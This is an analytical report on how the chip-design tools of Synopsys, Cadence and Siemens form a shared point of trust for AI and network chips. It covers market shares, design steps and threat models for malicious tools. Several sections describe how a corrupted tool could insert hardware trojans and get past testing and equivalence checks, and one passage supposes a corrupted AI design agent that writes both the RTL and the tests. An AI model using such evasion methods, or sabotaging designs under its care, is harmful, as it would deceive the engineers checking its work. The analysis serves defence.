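# Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens chip-design tools as a shared point of trust for AI chips

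## How chip-design software works and what it means to trust it

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design computer chips. Engineers describe in code what a chip should do. Programs called design tools then turn that code, step by step, into the geometric patterns that a factory prints on silicon, and check the result for errors. Three suppliers make most of the tools used for advanced chips: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics. Their customers are design houses such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design chips and pay a separate factory, called a foundry, to make them.

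A design house relies on each tool to do what its supplier promises. When many design houses rely on the same tool, it becomes a common point of trust, whose corruption could harm all of them at once. The worry is a malicious tool, one that secretly alters a design or hides a fault in it, whether because of its maker, an insider or an intruder. The seriousness of this risk depends a good deal on what the tools do and who examines the results.

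### From code to layout

A class exercise at Cornell University is small enough to follow through most of the design process. Students design a circuit that sorts four 8-bit numbers into increasing order. They write it at the register-transfer level (RTL), which means the code describes what the chip does in each clock cycle. The sorter uses five copies of a block, only a few lines long, that compares two numbers and outputs the smaller and the larger.

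Some teams start one step earlier, with high-level synthesis, which converts a program in a language such as C or MATLAB into RTL and assigns each operation to a clock cycle. *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) reports that engineers mostly check the result by simulating it and comparing it with the original program, and calls a mathematical proof that the two agree an open problem. *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* (2024) lists such proofs among the ordinary steps, so practice may have changed. The checks after logic synthesis use the RTL as their reference, so any unintended change that high-level synthesis introduces counts as part of the design from then on.

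Logic synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and registers in the design and the wires between them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) compares this to compiling software. The tool also needs a target speed and a cell library, the set of ready-made gates it may use, with models of their logic, timing and geometry. In the front-end half of Cornell's *ECE 6745 Tutorial 6*, Synopsys Design Compiler takes the sorter's RTL and a target of 700 picoseconds per clock cycle and writes a netlist with timing and area reports. The tool has a lot of freedom in how it implements the code, such as choosing among several kinds of adder circuit for a plus sign. Cornell tells students to read the warnings carefully because Design Compiler usually keeps running even when something is badly wrong and can produce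 a completely incorrect netlist.

Engineers then check the netlist against the RTL in two ways. Gate-level simulation feeds both the same inputs and compares the outputs. Equivalence checking tests mathematically whether the two describe circuits that compute the same thing, and produces either a pass or a list of differences for verification engineers to review. In a similar exercise, Wang and Oruklu (2013), in *ECE429 Lab9*, take a small accumulator circuit through Synopsys synthesis and Cadence layout, then check the final design with Synopsys Formality. A check is independent if its software, libraries and inputs come from neither the tool being checked nor that tool's supplier. By that standard, Formality can be independent of the layout tool in this exercise but not of the synthesis tool, because Synopsys supplies both Formality and the synthesis tool.

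Place and route positions the gates on the chip and draws the wires between them. The back-end half of Cornell's *ECE 6745 Tutorial 6* uses Cadence Innovus for this step. Innovus takes the netlist, the timing constraints and the cell library's physical data, and produces a layout file, the geometric description that goes to the foundry. The tutorial uses the GDSII format for this file (OASIS is the other common format). Students view the layout on screen and read a new set of reports.

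Innovus also writes a new netlist, because it has changed the original. Some signals would have reached their registers too early, so the tool delayed them with buffers, which are gates that pass a signal on unchanged. One input wire runs through four buffers in a row. Judging by the cell counts in the reports, at least 128 of the 520 cells in the finished sorter, about a quarter, were not in the original netlist. No engineer wrote these cells, but that is normal, so an unfamiliar gate is not in itself a warning sign.

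Before release comes sign-off, the final checks of timing, power and geometry:

- **Static timing analysis** takes the netlist, the delays of cells and wires, and the target speed, and works out whether every signal arrives in time. Engineers read the worst paths and adjust the design or the clock until all of them pass. The sorter's slowest path takes 607 picoseconds against a limit of 650. LibreLane's *Newcomers’ Tutorial*, a guide to an open-source design flow, points out that this analysis "tells nothing about the correctness of that function".
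- **Design-rule checking** takes the layout file and the foundry's rules, and lists every place where, say, two wires run too close together to manufacture. Layout engineers fix these. LibreLane runs the check with two different programs, since each has blind spots that the other covers.
- **The layout-versus-schematic check (LVS)** works out which circuit the shapes in the layout form and compares it with the netlist they should implement. The layout engineer gets a verdict and, if it is bad, tables of mismatches. The check catches shorted wires, loose ends and missing components, including ones that a tool error caused.

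How much an LVS check can catch depends largely on where the netlist came from. In mflowgen's *Greatest Common Divisor Pipe Cleaner*, an exercise for an open framework that scripts design flows, Innovus supplies both the layout and the final netlist to Calibre, the Siemens checking tool. If Innovus added the same extra gate to both, they would still match, so someone also has to compare the final netlist with the RTL. LVS depends on the cell library too, because the layout from Innovus contains only the wires, and a separate step merges in the shapes of the cells.

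The last tool, a test-pattern generator, takes the netlist, works out where manufacturing defects could occur, and produces input patterns that would make each defect visible at an output. Test engineers check how many of the possible defects the patterns cover, and test equipment applies the patterns to the finished chips. The results show whether a chip matches its netlist. If the netlist already contains something unwanted, a chip that also contains it still passes.

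### Why nobody reads the output

Of everything these tools produce, people mostly read the reports. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) likewise asks companies that make aircraft electronics to review the synthesis and place-and-route reports to make sure that the tool ran properly. This is a sensible check for accidental errors but a weak one against a malicious tool, because the program that did the work also wrote the report.

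A person can read the sorter's netlist, though it is unpleasant. Each comparison block, a few lines of RTL, becomes roughly 50 gates with names like U45, joined by wires with names like n22. Stronger optimization settings also remove the boundaries between blocks, which makes it harder to tell which gates belong to which block. Nvidia's Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Someone who looked at one transistor per second, without sleep, would need more than 10,000 years, and would still have to work out what the transistors compute together.

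Inspecting the tool is not much easier. Basu and colleagues measured Design Compiler at roughly 290 megabytes of compiled code, and the open-source synthesis tool Yosys at more than 800,000 lines of source code. Outsiders can read Yosys's source, but its size makes a full review difficult.

### Hardware trojans and the limits of testing

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the part that does the harm. *TrojanLoC* (2025) distinguishes payloads that change what the chip computes, leak information, stop the chip from working or degrade its performance. Some trojans are always active. According to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), most of the stealthy ones activate only on a rare value or after a long sequence of events, so simulation, random testing and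 factory tests may never trigger them.

A hardware trojan's trigger that watches n input bits can be set to fire on one of 2^n combinations, as *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) notes. If it fires on one particular 64-bit value, out of about 1.8 × 10^19, a trillion random inputs have about a 5 in 100 million chance of hitting it. Trying every value once, at a billion per second, would take about 585 years. The same trillion inputs would hit a 32-bit trigger about 230 times. If the trojan requires two particular 64-bit values in a row, the chance drops to about 3 in 10^27.

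Besides random tests, engineers write tests for the features in the specification and for awkward cases they can think of. A trigger value appears in no specification, so these targeted tests help only if the attacker picked a value that someone has a reason to try. Test runs can also be far smaller than a trillion. The random run that Cornell's students replay on their netlist sorts 100 sets of four numbers, out of about 4.3 billion possible.

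Equivalence checking avoids this problem because it covers all inputs, not just a sample. If synthesis adds a trojan that changes the output for even one rare input, the netlist is no longer equivalent to the RTL. The equivalence checker is therefore probably a design house's most important protection against trojans that enter after the RTL stage. However, it is also a design tool, and it usually comes from one of the same three suppliers.

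### Tools that transform and tools that check

High-level synthesis, logic synthesis, and place and route transform a design. Simulation, equivalence checking, timing analysis, design-rule checking and LVS only check it. Test-pattern generation also belongs with the checking tools, though it helps check the finished chip rather than the design. Some products do both jobs; Innovus, for instance, can check the connections in its own layout. Fischler, Edel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices* that a defective synthesis tool may put defects into a design, while a defective simulation or testing tool may fail to detect them. They wrote about accidental defects in programmable chips for aircraft, but the distinction also applies to deliberate ones.

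A corrupted transforming tool can insert a trojan into a clean design on its own, but an uncorrupted checking tool can find the alteration in the netlist or layout. Basu and colleagues therefore argue that the malicious synthesis tools proposed earlier would fail in a complete design flow, where the equivalence check after synthesis would expose them.

A corrupted checking tool adds no fault of its own to the chip. It does harm only when it hides a fault from another source, such as an ordinary bug, a trojan in a circuit block that the design house bought, or a second corrupted tool. A model checker is a program that tests whether a design can ever break a stated rule. Basu and colleagues give the example of one that examines fewer clock cycles than the engineer asked for, without reporting it. They judge that no later tool in the flow would detect this.

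Aviation practice generally treats tools that can introduce an error as more suspect than tools that only check for errors, according to a Cadence paper on DO-254, the design standard for aircraft electronics. This seems right for accidents, since an error caused by a bug in the synthesis tool would get through only if a bug in the checker happened to hide it. An attacker can create such a pair of bugs on purpose, and would find that easiest where one supplier makes both tools.

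### Three kinds of dependence

Computer security traditionally has three goals: integrity, confidentiality and availability. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) applies them to design tools. A design house depends on its supplier for all three. Integrity means that the tool does what its supplier says it does and nothing else. Confidentiality means that the tool doesn't leak the design, which it has to read to do its work, and availability means that neither the supplier nor its government can withdraw the tool. The paper mentions export restrictions on commercial design software as one reason for the growing interest in open-source tools.

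Integrity is the main concern here because its failures end up in the silicon, where a software update can rarely remove them, and reach customers who have never heard of the tool. A design house would notice a withdrawn licence almost at once. A leak could stay secret for years and seriously harm the owner, but the chip would still do what its designers intended.

*Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* (Knechtel, Kavun and colleagues, 2020) shows how a synthesis tool can produce a netlist that is logically correct but insecure, even with no malice involved. One way to protect a secret bit is to split it into three parts that the circuit never processes together, so that the chip's power consumption does not reveal the bit. This protection depends on the order of the operations, which does not affect the final result. An ordinary synthesis tool may therefore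 reorder the operations to improve timing and leak the secret. An equivalence checker would pass the netlist because its function is the same. A malicious tool could make the same change deliberately, and it would be hard to tell from normal optimization.

The evidence has to settle whether one corrupted tool could alter the chips of many design houses and get past the checks those houses actually run, some of which they may have bought from the tool's supplier.

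## Market and product records: which AI and network chips depend on which tools

A corrupted tool can only affect the design houses that run it, so it matters which tools each one uses. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a market analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85%. It puts 2025 revenue at about $8 billion for Synopsys, $5.3 billion for Cadence, and between $2.2 and $2.5 billion for Siemens EDA. The Siemens figure is the least certain because Siemens reports its design tools together with other industrial software.

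The 85% figure needs some caution. It roughly matches the three firms' revenue of about $16 billion divided by a market of $18 billion, but that revenue includes ready-made circuit blocks, hardware for testing designs, and simulation software that car and aircraft makers also buy. The industry body ESD Alliance (2026) reports a larger market, with revenue of $5.75 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 12.7% on a year earlier. Those figures imply an annual rate of around $20 billion in early 2025, and the three firms' revenue would be about three-quarters of that. Less than half of the Alliance's total comes from the two categories that cover chip-design tools, and licensed circuit blocks account for another 41%. The Alliance collects each company's revenue in confidence and publishes only totals, so the firms' shares can't be calculated from its data.

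The three firms' share of the tools for advanced chips is probably higher than either calculation suggests. Kundojjala and colleagues write that every advanced chip depends on the three firms' software, and that no other supplier holds more than 5% of any core category. But revenue share doesn't show how many design houses run the same program. Finding that out requires looking at each step of the design process separately.

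### Shares at each step

At several steps, one product dominates. Most of the shares below come from Kundojjala and colleagues. The share for power sign-off, the check that every part of the chip gets a steady enough voltage, comes from the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) review of Synopsys's purchase of the simulation company Ansys. That review, *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys, Inc. of ANSYS, Inc* (2025), gives estimates for 2023 as ranges.

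| Step | Main products | Share of the leading product |
|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler and Fusion Compiler, Cadence Genus | Design Compiler, 84–85% |
| Place and route | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus, Siemens Aprisa | No dominant product |
| Timing sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime, Cadence Tempus | PrimeTime, over 90% |
| Power sign-off | RedHawk (Ansys, now Synopsys), Cadence Voltus, Siemens mPower | RedHawk, 70–80% |
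| Design-rule checking and LVS | Siemens Calibre, Synopsys IC Validator, Cadence Pegasus | Calibre, over 85% |
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium | VCS, 45–50%; Xcelium, 40–45% |
| Equivalence checking | Synopsys Formality, Cadence Conformal | Not established |
| Test-pattern generation | Synopsys TestMAX, Siemens Tessent, Cadence Modus | Not established |

If these numbers are roughly right, most design houses use Synopsys for both synthesis and timing sign-off, because shares of 84% and 90% must overlap across at least 74% of the market. This is only a rough guide, since the shares measure revenue rather than chips and a large design house may pay for two tools that do the same job.

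Timing analysis doesn't test whether the logic is correct, so that overlap matters less than the one between synthesis and equivalence checking, the main safeguard against a corrupted synthesis tool. The CMA looked only at tools the merger might affect, which did not include equivalence checking. It therefore remains unclear how many design houses use Synopsys's own checker to check the output of its synthesis tool.

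Place and route is the most contested of the steps that transform a design. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Innovus gained 10 to 15 percentage points on the older Synopsys tool between 2015 and 2020, and market shares then settled. A corrupted layout tool would therefore reach fewer design houses than a corrupted synthesis tool.

The table also makes the products look more separate than they are. Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told investors in 2024 that Fusion Compiler combines synthesis, place and route, and sign-off by giving them a single data model. Engineers get fewer mismatches between steps, but a mistake or a malicious change in shared code could affect both the design and the first check of it.

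Estimates for a single step can also differ widely. For tools that estimate a chip's power consumption from its RTL, a small market in the merger case, the CMA put the combined share of Synopsys and Ansys at 40–50%. Simpson Thacher (2025), a law firm, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put it above 60%, while Schnitger Corp's *US FTC weighs in on Synopsys + Ansys, enters public comment period* (2025) gives 70%. A footnote in the CMA decision mentions an outside estimate of 89% for 2022. Some suppliers could not say how much of a product's revenue came from each use, and the CMA gave more weight to internal documents and customers' opinions. It seems best to read "over 90%" for PrimeTime as "nearly everyone" rather than as a precise figure.

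### What the Ansys merger changed

On 14 July 2025 Synopsys (2025) announced that it had every approval it needed to buy Ansys, and the $35 billion deal closed that month. The FTC's final order required Ansys to sell PowerArtist, its tool for early power estimates, and Synopsys to sell its software for designing optical devices, both to the American company Keysight. The European Commission had set matching conditions in January 2025, according to MLex's *Synopsys sees EU Commission release text of conditional nod for Ansys deal* (2026). The CMA's *Synopsys / Ansys merger inquiry* page lists the sale to Keysight as completed on 17 October 2025.

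Synopsys kept RedHawk, Ansys's power sign-off tool, which matters more here. Before the merger, a design house could use Synopsys for synthesis and timing and a separate company for power sign-off. The merger put these tools under one company and removed an independent supplier from the sign-off stage. The separation was already incomplete, because Synopsys and Ansys had been partners since 2017 and Synopsys had put some of RedHawk's analysis into its own layout software. Power sign-off also looks for voltage drops rather than wrong logic, so it was never much of a defence against a small hardware trojan.

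About half of the customers who responded to the CMA said that switching away from RedHawk would be difficult or very difficult, and one thought it could take five years or more of engineering work. The main alternative is Cadence's Voltus, which had 20–30% of the market and which many customers rated as strong. Siemens had at most 5%.

The CMA considered whether Synopsys might abuse its position commercially. It found that Synopsys would have some ability to make RedHawk work badly with rivals' tools but no incentive to do so, because customers would notice and more of them would drop RedHawk than would move to Synopsys. This reasoning doesn't apply to a malicious tool, because a hidden change is designed to go unnoticed.

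Chip designers also depend on Synopsys for ready-made parts of chips, which it licenses. According to Synopsys's own estimates in the decision, it supplies 60–70% of the market for wired interface blocks, which let chips communicate with each other, 50–60% for embedded memories and 30–40% for physical libraries. Interface blocks are especially important for network chips and for AI accelerators that work in large groups. If a design house gets both its tools and its library from Synopsys, a check that uses another company's software but the same library is not fully independent.

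### How foundries narrow the choice

Foundries certify tools for their manufacturing processes, which limits a design house's choice of tools. The CMA heard that certification was especially important for the final checks, and one customer preferred to design only with certified tools. Foundries lack the capacity to test every product, so certified tools gain an advantage that has little to do with the quality of competing tools.

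For some steps, using a particular tool is close to a requirement. Kundojjala and colleagues report that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, expects layouts to pass Calibre before manufacture, and that Samsung and Intel do the same. Foundries also begin work with the tool suppliers about 24 months before a new process enters production, to prepare the rules and models that designers will need. The 3-nanometre generation has more than 25,000 design rules. A supplier that joins late has to get these rules and models right before a cautious customer will trust its tool to check a chip.

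Certification of a tool for transistor-level power analysis can take years. Synopsys and Ansys told the CMA that Siemens's mPower entered this market in 2019 and gained certification in 2021. Synopsys developed its own product in 2004 but did not get it certified until 2015.

Certification shows a design house that a tool's results are good enough for manufacture. It protects against inaccurate tools but doesn't include a search for hidden code, so a malicious tool that behaved normally on the foundry's test designs could presumably pass. The foundries' preference for Calibre helps in one respect, because most advanced layouts are made with a Synopsys or Cadence tool and then checked with one from Siemens. However, it also means that nearly everyone relies on the same tool for that check. A design house can still run an uncertified tool as an extra check, as long as the layout has also passed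 the certified one.

### Which companies use which tools

Evidence about particular companies is patchier. The CMA names Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Apple and Microsoft among the customers for design and analysis software, but its published decision omits customers' names from most of the detailed evidence. The suppliers often tell investors about an unnamed "hyperscaler", meaning one of the largest cloud companies. In early 2025 Synopsys said that an American hyperscaler had completed a 2-nanometre test chip using only Synopsys's design flow. Cadence says that a hyperscaler has adopted Cadence's full set of digital tools for the customer's first AI chip designed with tools the customer manages itself.

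The clearest records for Nvidia concern business relations. Verdantix's *Why Semiconductor Design Is Ground Zero For AI-Accelerated Engineering* describes partnerships that Nvidia announced with all three suppliers in March 2026. Siemens' *From specification to signoff* shows that an Nvidia engineer sat on a panel at Siemens' 2025 user conference with people from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and AMD. Google joined a similar panel, according to Siemens' *Is Agentic IC Design the Next Big Thing?* (2025). Sitting on a supplier's panel is weak evidence of using its tools, and none of these records show which program turned the RTL of a particular Nvidia or Google chip into a netlist.

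AMD has worked with Synopsys on automated design workflows, according to Burke (2026) in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. After AMD bought the chip company Xilinx in 2022, it had overlapping contracts, and Synopsys and Cadence competed for the combined one. Kundojjala and colleagues, who report this, don't name the winner. They also report that Intel has been Synopsys's largest customer for more than two decades, although Cadence has been gaining ground there.

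Broadcom and Marvell design chips for other companies as well as their own network chips. They hold tool licences on behalf of cloud companies that want custom AI chips. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Broadcom's custom-chip group spends $200–500 million a year on tools, licensed blocks and testing hardware. They mention Broadcom's partnership with Cadence on AI agents, but this doesn't show which tools Broadcom uses at each step, and they name no supplier for Marvell. If an intruder altered the copy of a tool at either company, the change could end up in several clients' AI chips even if the supplier's official release was clean.

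Even without a list of the tools each company uses, it is very likely that the main designers of AI and network chips depend on all three firms to some degree. Synopsys told investors in 2019 that it had a 100% share at 12 nanometres and below, and Cadence said in 2022 that all of the top 20 semiconductor companies used its digital software. These are sales claims, and "used" may cover a single licence. But they can both be true if the largest design houses buy from both suppliers, which is also what the CMA heard. The foundries' preference for Calibre suggests that these designers depend on Siemens as well.

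It is harder to say how thoroughly they mix the three suppliers' tools. A typical design flow contains between five and twenty software products, and customers told the CMA that they choose the best one for each step. Around half said that a diversity of suppliers was important to them, and some pay for two products with the same function. However, Kundojjala and colleagues describe multi-year contracts that cover a supplier's whole range. A customer whose contract already covers Synopsys's synthesis, layout and sign-off tools has little reason to try Cadence's synthesis tool. In 2023 Synopsys claimed that about two-thirds of 3-nanometre designs used its flows exclusively.

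Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can have contracts with every supplier but use mainly one supplier's tools for a given project. Customers told the CMA that they wanted quality and bargaining power. A company that buys for those reasons may well use one firm's tools for synthesis and another's for layout without ever using one firm's checker on the output of the other's tools.

### In-house and Chinese tools

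Some large companies write part of their own design software. Google, for example, has used its AlphaChip system to arrange the large blocks on its TPU chips, which is one part of place and route. IBM long developed many of its own tools, but Kundojjala and colleagues list it among the companies now adopting Cadence's AI-assisted layout software. Several of the largest customers told the CMA they could build workarounds if Synopsys made its tools less compatible with others, but some large customers doubted they could. Such a workaround moves data between programs, which is a much smaller job than replacing a synthesis or sign-off tool.

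Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, gives some idea of how hard it is to rewrite these tools from scratch. It was the largest supplier in the late 1980s when it decided to rewrite its entire range. The new version came out in 1992, years late, and was slow and full of bugs. By then Cadence had overtaken Mentor. The tools have only become larger since. Open-source tools are another option, but they also have limits.

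Chinese suppliers are the other exception. The CMA estimated that Empyrean, for example, had 5–10% of the market for transistor-level power analysis in 2023. Empyrean's certification covers foundries in China, and the CMA found no evidence for the merging companies' claim that it was a growing threat to them. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Chinese suppliers have been taking customers from Synopsys mainly for older manufacturing processes, which leading AI chips do not use. A domestic tool would make a Chinese design house dependent on a Chinese company instead of an American one, but would leave open whether the tool does what it should.

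### The 2025 export restriction

In late May 2025 the US government restricted the sale of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restriction in early July. This is good evidence that design houses depend on the three firms for access to tools, since one government decision threatened the supply to China's entire chip industry.

The way suppliers license their tools strengthens this dependence. Under the old permanent licences, a customer who stopped paying for updates could keep using the version it had. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that most licences now run for a fixed period, and a customer who stops paying loses the tool. They report that Synopsys's revenue from China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year. Five weeks of restrictions can't explain all of that fall, and Kundojjala and colleagues also point to earlier controls and local competition. In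 the same year, Cadence's Chinese business grew faster than the company had forecast.

The restriction shows that a government can change the suppliers' behaviour within days. It does not show a risk to integrity, because it was public, concerned who could buy the software, and did not change what the programs did. Ordering a company to refuse a sale is very different from getting it to secretly alter a product and hide the change from its own engineers.

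### AI agents as a new shared layer

Since 2025 the suppliers have been adding AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out design work over many steps. Cadence bought a start-up called ChipStack in November 2025 and launched an agent under that name in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a group of agents for designing blocks, testing them and finding bugs. Burke reports that in July 2026 Synopsys presented an agent that tests designs on its own, Cadence extended its agents from single chips to whole systems, and Siemens added agents that verify their own work. Synopsys claimed that its agent reaches tested RTL up to 50 times faster, which is the company's best case.

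The AI agents from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens run largely on Nvidia's software, according to Downing's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026) reports that one Cadence agent uses Nvidia's Nemotron language models and relies on Nvidia's OpenShell software for security. Nvidia also invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025. It is now a customer of all three firms, a supplier to them and a part-owner of one, while its competitors use the same firms' tools to design rival chips. Nvidia's minority stake gives it no obvious way to alter Synopsys's tools. The shared software is more relevant, because a flaw in it could affect products from all three companies.

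OpenAI has also joined this layer, through a multi-year agreement that Synopsys (2026) announced on 30 September 2026. The two companies will work together as preferred partners under the name GPT-Synopsys. Two days earlier, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) described seven Synopsys agents that can work with a customer's own models and agents, with general release due by the end of 2026. Design houses that buy the same Synopsys product may therefore end up with quite different combinations of models.

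For now, the new agents "all answer to older tools", according to Downing's survey. An agent may write code and choose settings, but the established programs still produce the netlist and decide whether a layout passes. In All About Industries' *When AI No Longer Just Assists but Controls EDA Workflows*, Siemens argues that specialised agents are needed because general-purpose ones can't reliably configure design tools and may lose track in a long chain of them. Siemens sells a specialised agent, so it has an interest in saying this.

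The old tools limit what a corrupted agent could do after the RTL stage. They help much less if the agent wrote the RTL, because the later checks use that code as their reference. If another agent from the same supplier also wrote the tests, an engineer may never look at the corrupted lines.

### A shared supplier, product or release

The designers of advanced AI and network chips almost certainly share suppliers. An intruder or insider with wide access at Synopsys could in principle affect synthesis, timing and power sign-off, equivalence checking and many licensed circuit blocks. Such a compromise would have the greatest reach but also require the most access, because these are separate products and some came from acquisitions.

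Most of the chips probably also share particular products. Calibre and PrimeTime are the closest to universal, but both only check designs. Design Compiler is the more serious case, because it writes the netlist and has perhaps 84% of its market. One lasting change to its code could put something unwanted into many companies' designs. The number of chips affected would depend on the independent checks each company runs.

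It is much less certain that many chips share a release. Kundojjala and colleagues write that customers always run the latest version because their licences include updates. This is doubtful for projects already under way. A design takes 12 to 24 months, and updating a tool used early in the process can mean repeating later steps, so a team has good reason to keep the version it started with. Different projects are therefore likely to be on different releases at any given time, even within one company. A single bad release would reach only some of them, but those projects might keep using it for months after the supplier had replaced it.

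## Threat models: who could corrupt a tool and what it would need to know

A threat model sets out who an attacker might be, what they can reach and what they want. For design tools, the usual starting point is a lecture about ordinary software, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). It showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, can plant a backdoor that appears in no source code.

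Thompson altered a C compiler to detect the code of Unix's login program and compile it into a version that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made the compiler also detect its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a clean copy. He could then delete the changes from the source, and the login program would still accept his password.

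Thompson's basic point applies to chips too, because engineers can review every line of the RTL and still get a netlist that contains something else. It also applies to the supplier's own reviews, since clean source code for a synthesis tool doesn't prove that the shipped program is clean. Thompson added that such changes get harder to detect at lower levels, and the netlist is about the lowest level most engineers ever look at.

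Other parts of Thompson's attack carry over badly to chip-design tools. His backdoor renewed itself because compilers compile their own successors. A synthesis tool never processes its own source code, so an attacker has to get the change into each new release some other way. Design houses also compare the netlist with the RTL, while software companies rarely compare a compiled program with its source. Thompson knew what to look for because he could read the login program's source, but an attacker who wants to alter AI chips from several companies faces different designs that their owners keep secret.

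### Scripts, delays and checkers

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov brought the argument to chip design in 2008 with a two-page paper, *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat*. They argued that an attacker could plant a trojan at nearly any point from logic synthesis onwards without altering the tool, because design houses run commercial tools through their own scripts. A malicious script can edit the RTL before synthesis or the netlist afterwards. Roy and colleagues thought the RTL was the easier target, since it is plain text and the synthesis tool then blends the addition into the rest of the circuit.

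One proposal for getting past testing is a hidden counter that keeps the trojan inactive for hours or weeks. Simulation is far slower than a real chip, so it would miss the trojan. A simulator running 1,000 clock cycles per second would need about 114 years to cover one hour of a chip running at 1 GHz. Model checkers would miss the trojan too, because they usually examine only a limited number of cycles. Also requiring a secret input could keep the trojan from activating by accident.

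The delay doesn't help against equivalence checking, because the checker compares the logic directly, without waiting for the counter. The trojan passes if the checker reads the RTL file that the script has already edited, since the netlist matches it, but the check fails if the checker reads the original from the design house's archive.

Roy and colleagues based their defence on the observation that checking a result can be easier than producing it. They suggested using different tools to create a small circuit that monitors the main one and shuts the chip down if it misbehaves. For example, the small circuit could test whether a random number generator's output still looks random. They admitted that their techniques might only slow down a well-resourced attacker. The same observation is a good reason to use an independent equivalence checker, which only has to decide whether an existing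 netlist is right, rather than find a good one.

### The possible attackers

| Attacker | Access | Customers within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier seeking commercial gain | Source code, build system, knowledge of how its tools work together | All of its customers, or a chosen few |
| Government that compels the supplier | The same, if enough staff cooperate and keep quiet | The same |
| Rogue employee at the supplier | The code that the employee works on | Users of one product |
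| Intruder in the supplier's build or delivery system | The finished program, after any review of the source | Everyone who installs the release, or one customer if the intruder alters a single delivery |
| Corrupted software dependency | Whatever the tool that loads it can read and write | Users of every tool that includes it, possibly from several suppliers |
| Insider or intruder at the design house | Scripts, settings, installed tools, libraries and the design itself | One design house and its clients |

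Basu and colleagues mainly suspect the supplier and give it two possible motives, one of which is commercial. The large tool companies also sell ready-made circuit blocks, so they compete with some of their own customers and could gain from sabotaging a rival block. They would probably make the block slightly slower or less reliable, since an outright failure would damage trust in the tool. This motive looks weak, because Synopsys would be risking its whole business to hurt one competing product.

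The other motive is political. A government could order a supplier to ship tools that put backdoors into chips designed abroad. This is more plausible, because a backdoor in another country's computers could be very useful to an intelligence service. But more people would have to keep the secret than in a break-in.

A rogue employee doesn't need the company's consent, but has to get the change past colleagues who read and test the code. An intruder in the build system, where the supplier's source code becomes the program that customers install, can avoid that review. This attack is the closest equivalent to Thompson's compiler, since the source code stays clean. Basu and colleagues explicitly leave out malware that modifies a tool, so their study omits the intruder, who may have less to lose than the attackers it covers.

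Dependencies are third-party software that a tool includes, for example to read compressed files. Cadence acknowledges in its 2024 annual report that attackers might exploit weaknesses in the open-source software it uses, as Hashmat and colleagues note. Their threat model combines known software attacks with known chip attacks and produces 717 possible attack routes. They rate 60 as highly feasible, meaning their study of open-source tools found strong evidence for the software attack and at least partial evidence for the chip attack. All 60 start with a compromised build process or with a vulnerability or weak configuration.

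Of the 717 routes, 216 are hardware trojans and backdoors, the largest group, but none of the 60 is in that group. Of the 60, 32 are ways to disrupt the tools or abuse access to them, and 28 are ways to tamper with a design. The ratings don't directly assess commercial tools, but they suggest that corrupting a tool is much easier than getting it to add a useful trojan.

*Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper (Areno, 2020), lists design tools, third-party plug-ins, design networks and insiders as separate routes of attack on a design house. Many plug-ins carry no digital signature, so an attacker could replace one on its way to the customer. *Trojans in Early Design Steps* (Polian, Becker and Regazzoni) describes a break-in at the design house as the most realistic way to get a malicious tool into use. Most tools are modular and take instructions from scripts,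 so the intruder may only need to replace one module or change some default settings.

### With and without an accomplice

Basu and colleagues distinguish attackers who have help inside the design house from those who don't. Developers of design tools often leave in debugging functions that customers don't know about, and a malicious supplier could add a hidden function that inserts a trojan. The tool can then stay harmless until an accomplice at the design house switches the function on for the right design. The accomplice doesn't have to make any script edits that coworkers might notice.

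Without an accomplice, an attacker has to program the tool to detect when to act. Basu and colleagues give the example of a high-level synthesis tool that searches the customer's C code for the repeated rounds of AES, a standard encryption method, and activates when it finds them.

A corrupted tool could work as a mass attack only if the attacker needs no accomplice inside the design houses. Recruiting an employee at each of twenty companies would be slow and risky, and an insider who can already edit the RTL has little need for a corrupted tool.

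### What a mass attack would have to do

Polian and colleagues divide a malicious tool's job into three parts: finding the place to alter, generating the malicious circuit, and inserting it so that later checks miss it. The tool has to do all three automatically and on the first attempt. A person studying an unfamiliar chip can guess, test and try again, but a tool that did this would leave a trail of strange results. Polian and colleagues thought a malicious tool of this kind was possible, but noted that nobody had yet worked out in detail how to build its parts.

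Encryption circuits are the easiest targets to find. Roy and colleagues point out that they contain well-known constants and unusual wiring patterns, which public standards fix. AI chips often contain encryption circuits, for example to check their own firmware. The circuits specific to AI are harder targets. Software could probably recognise a large array of multipliers, but it is much less clear how an attacker should corrupt one. A wrong product on one rare input would most likely have little effect on an AI model's calculation, which includes billions of other products.

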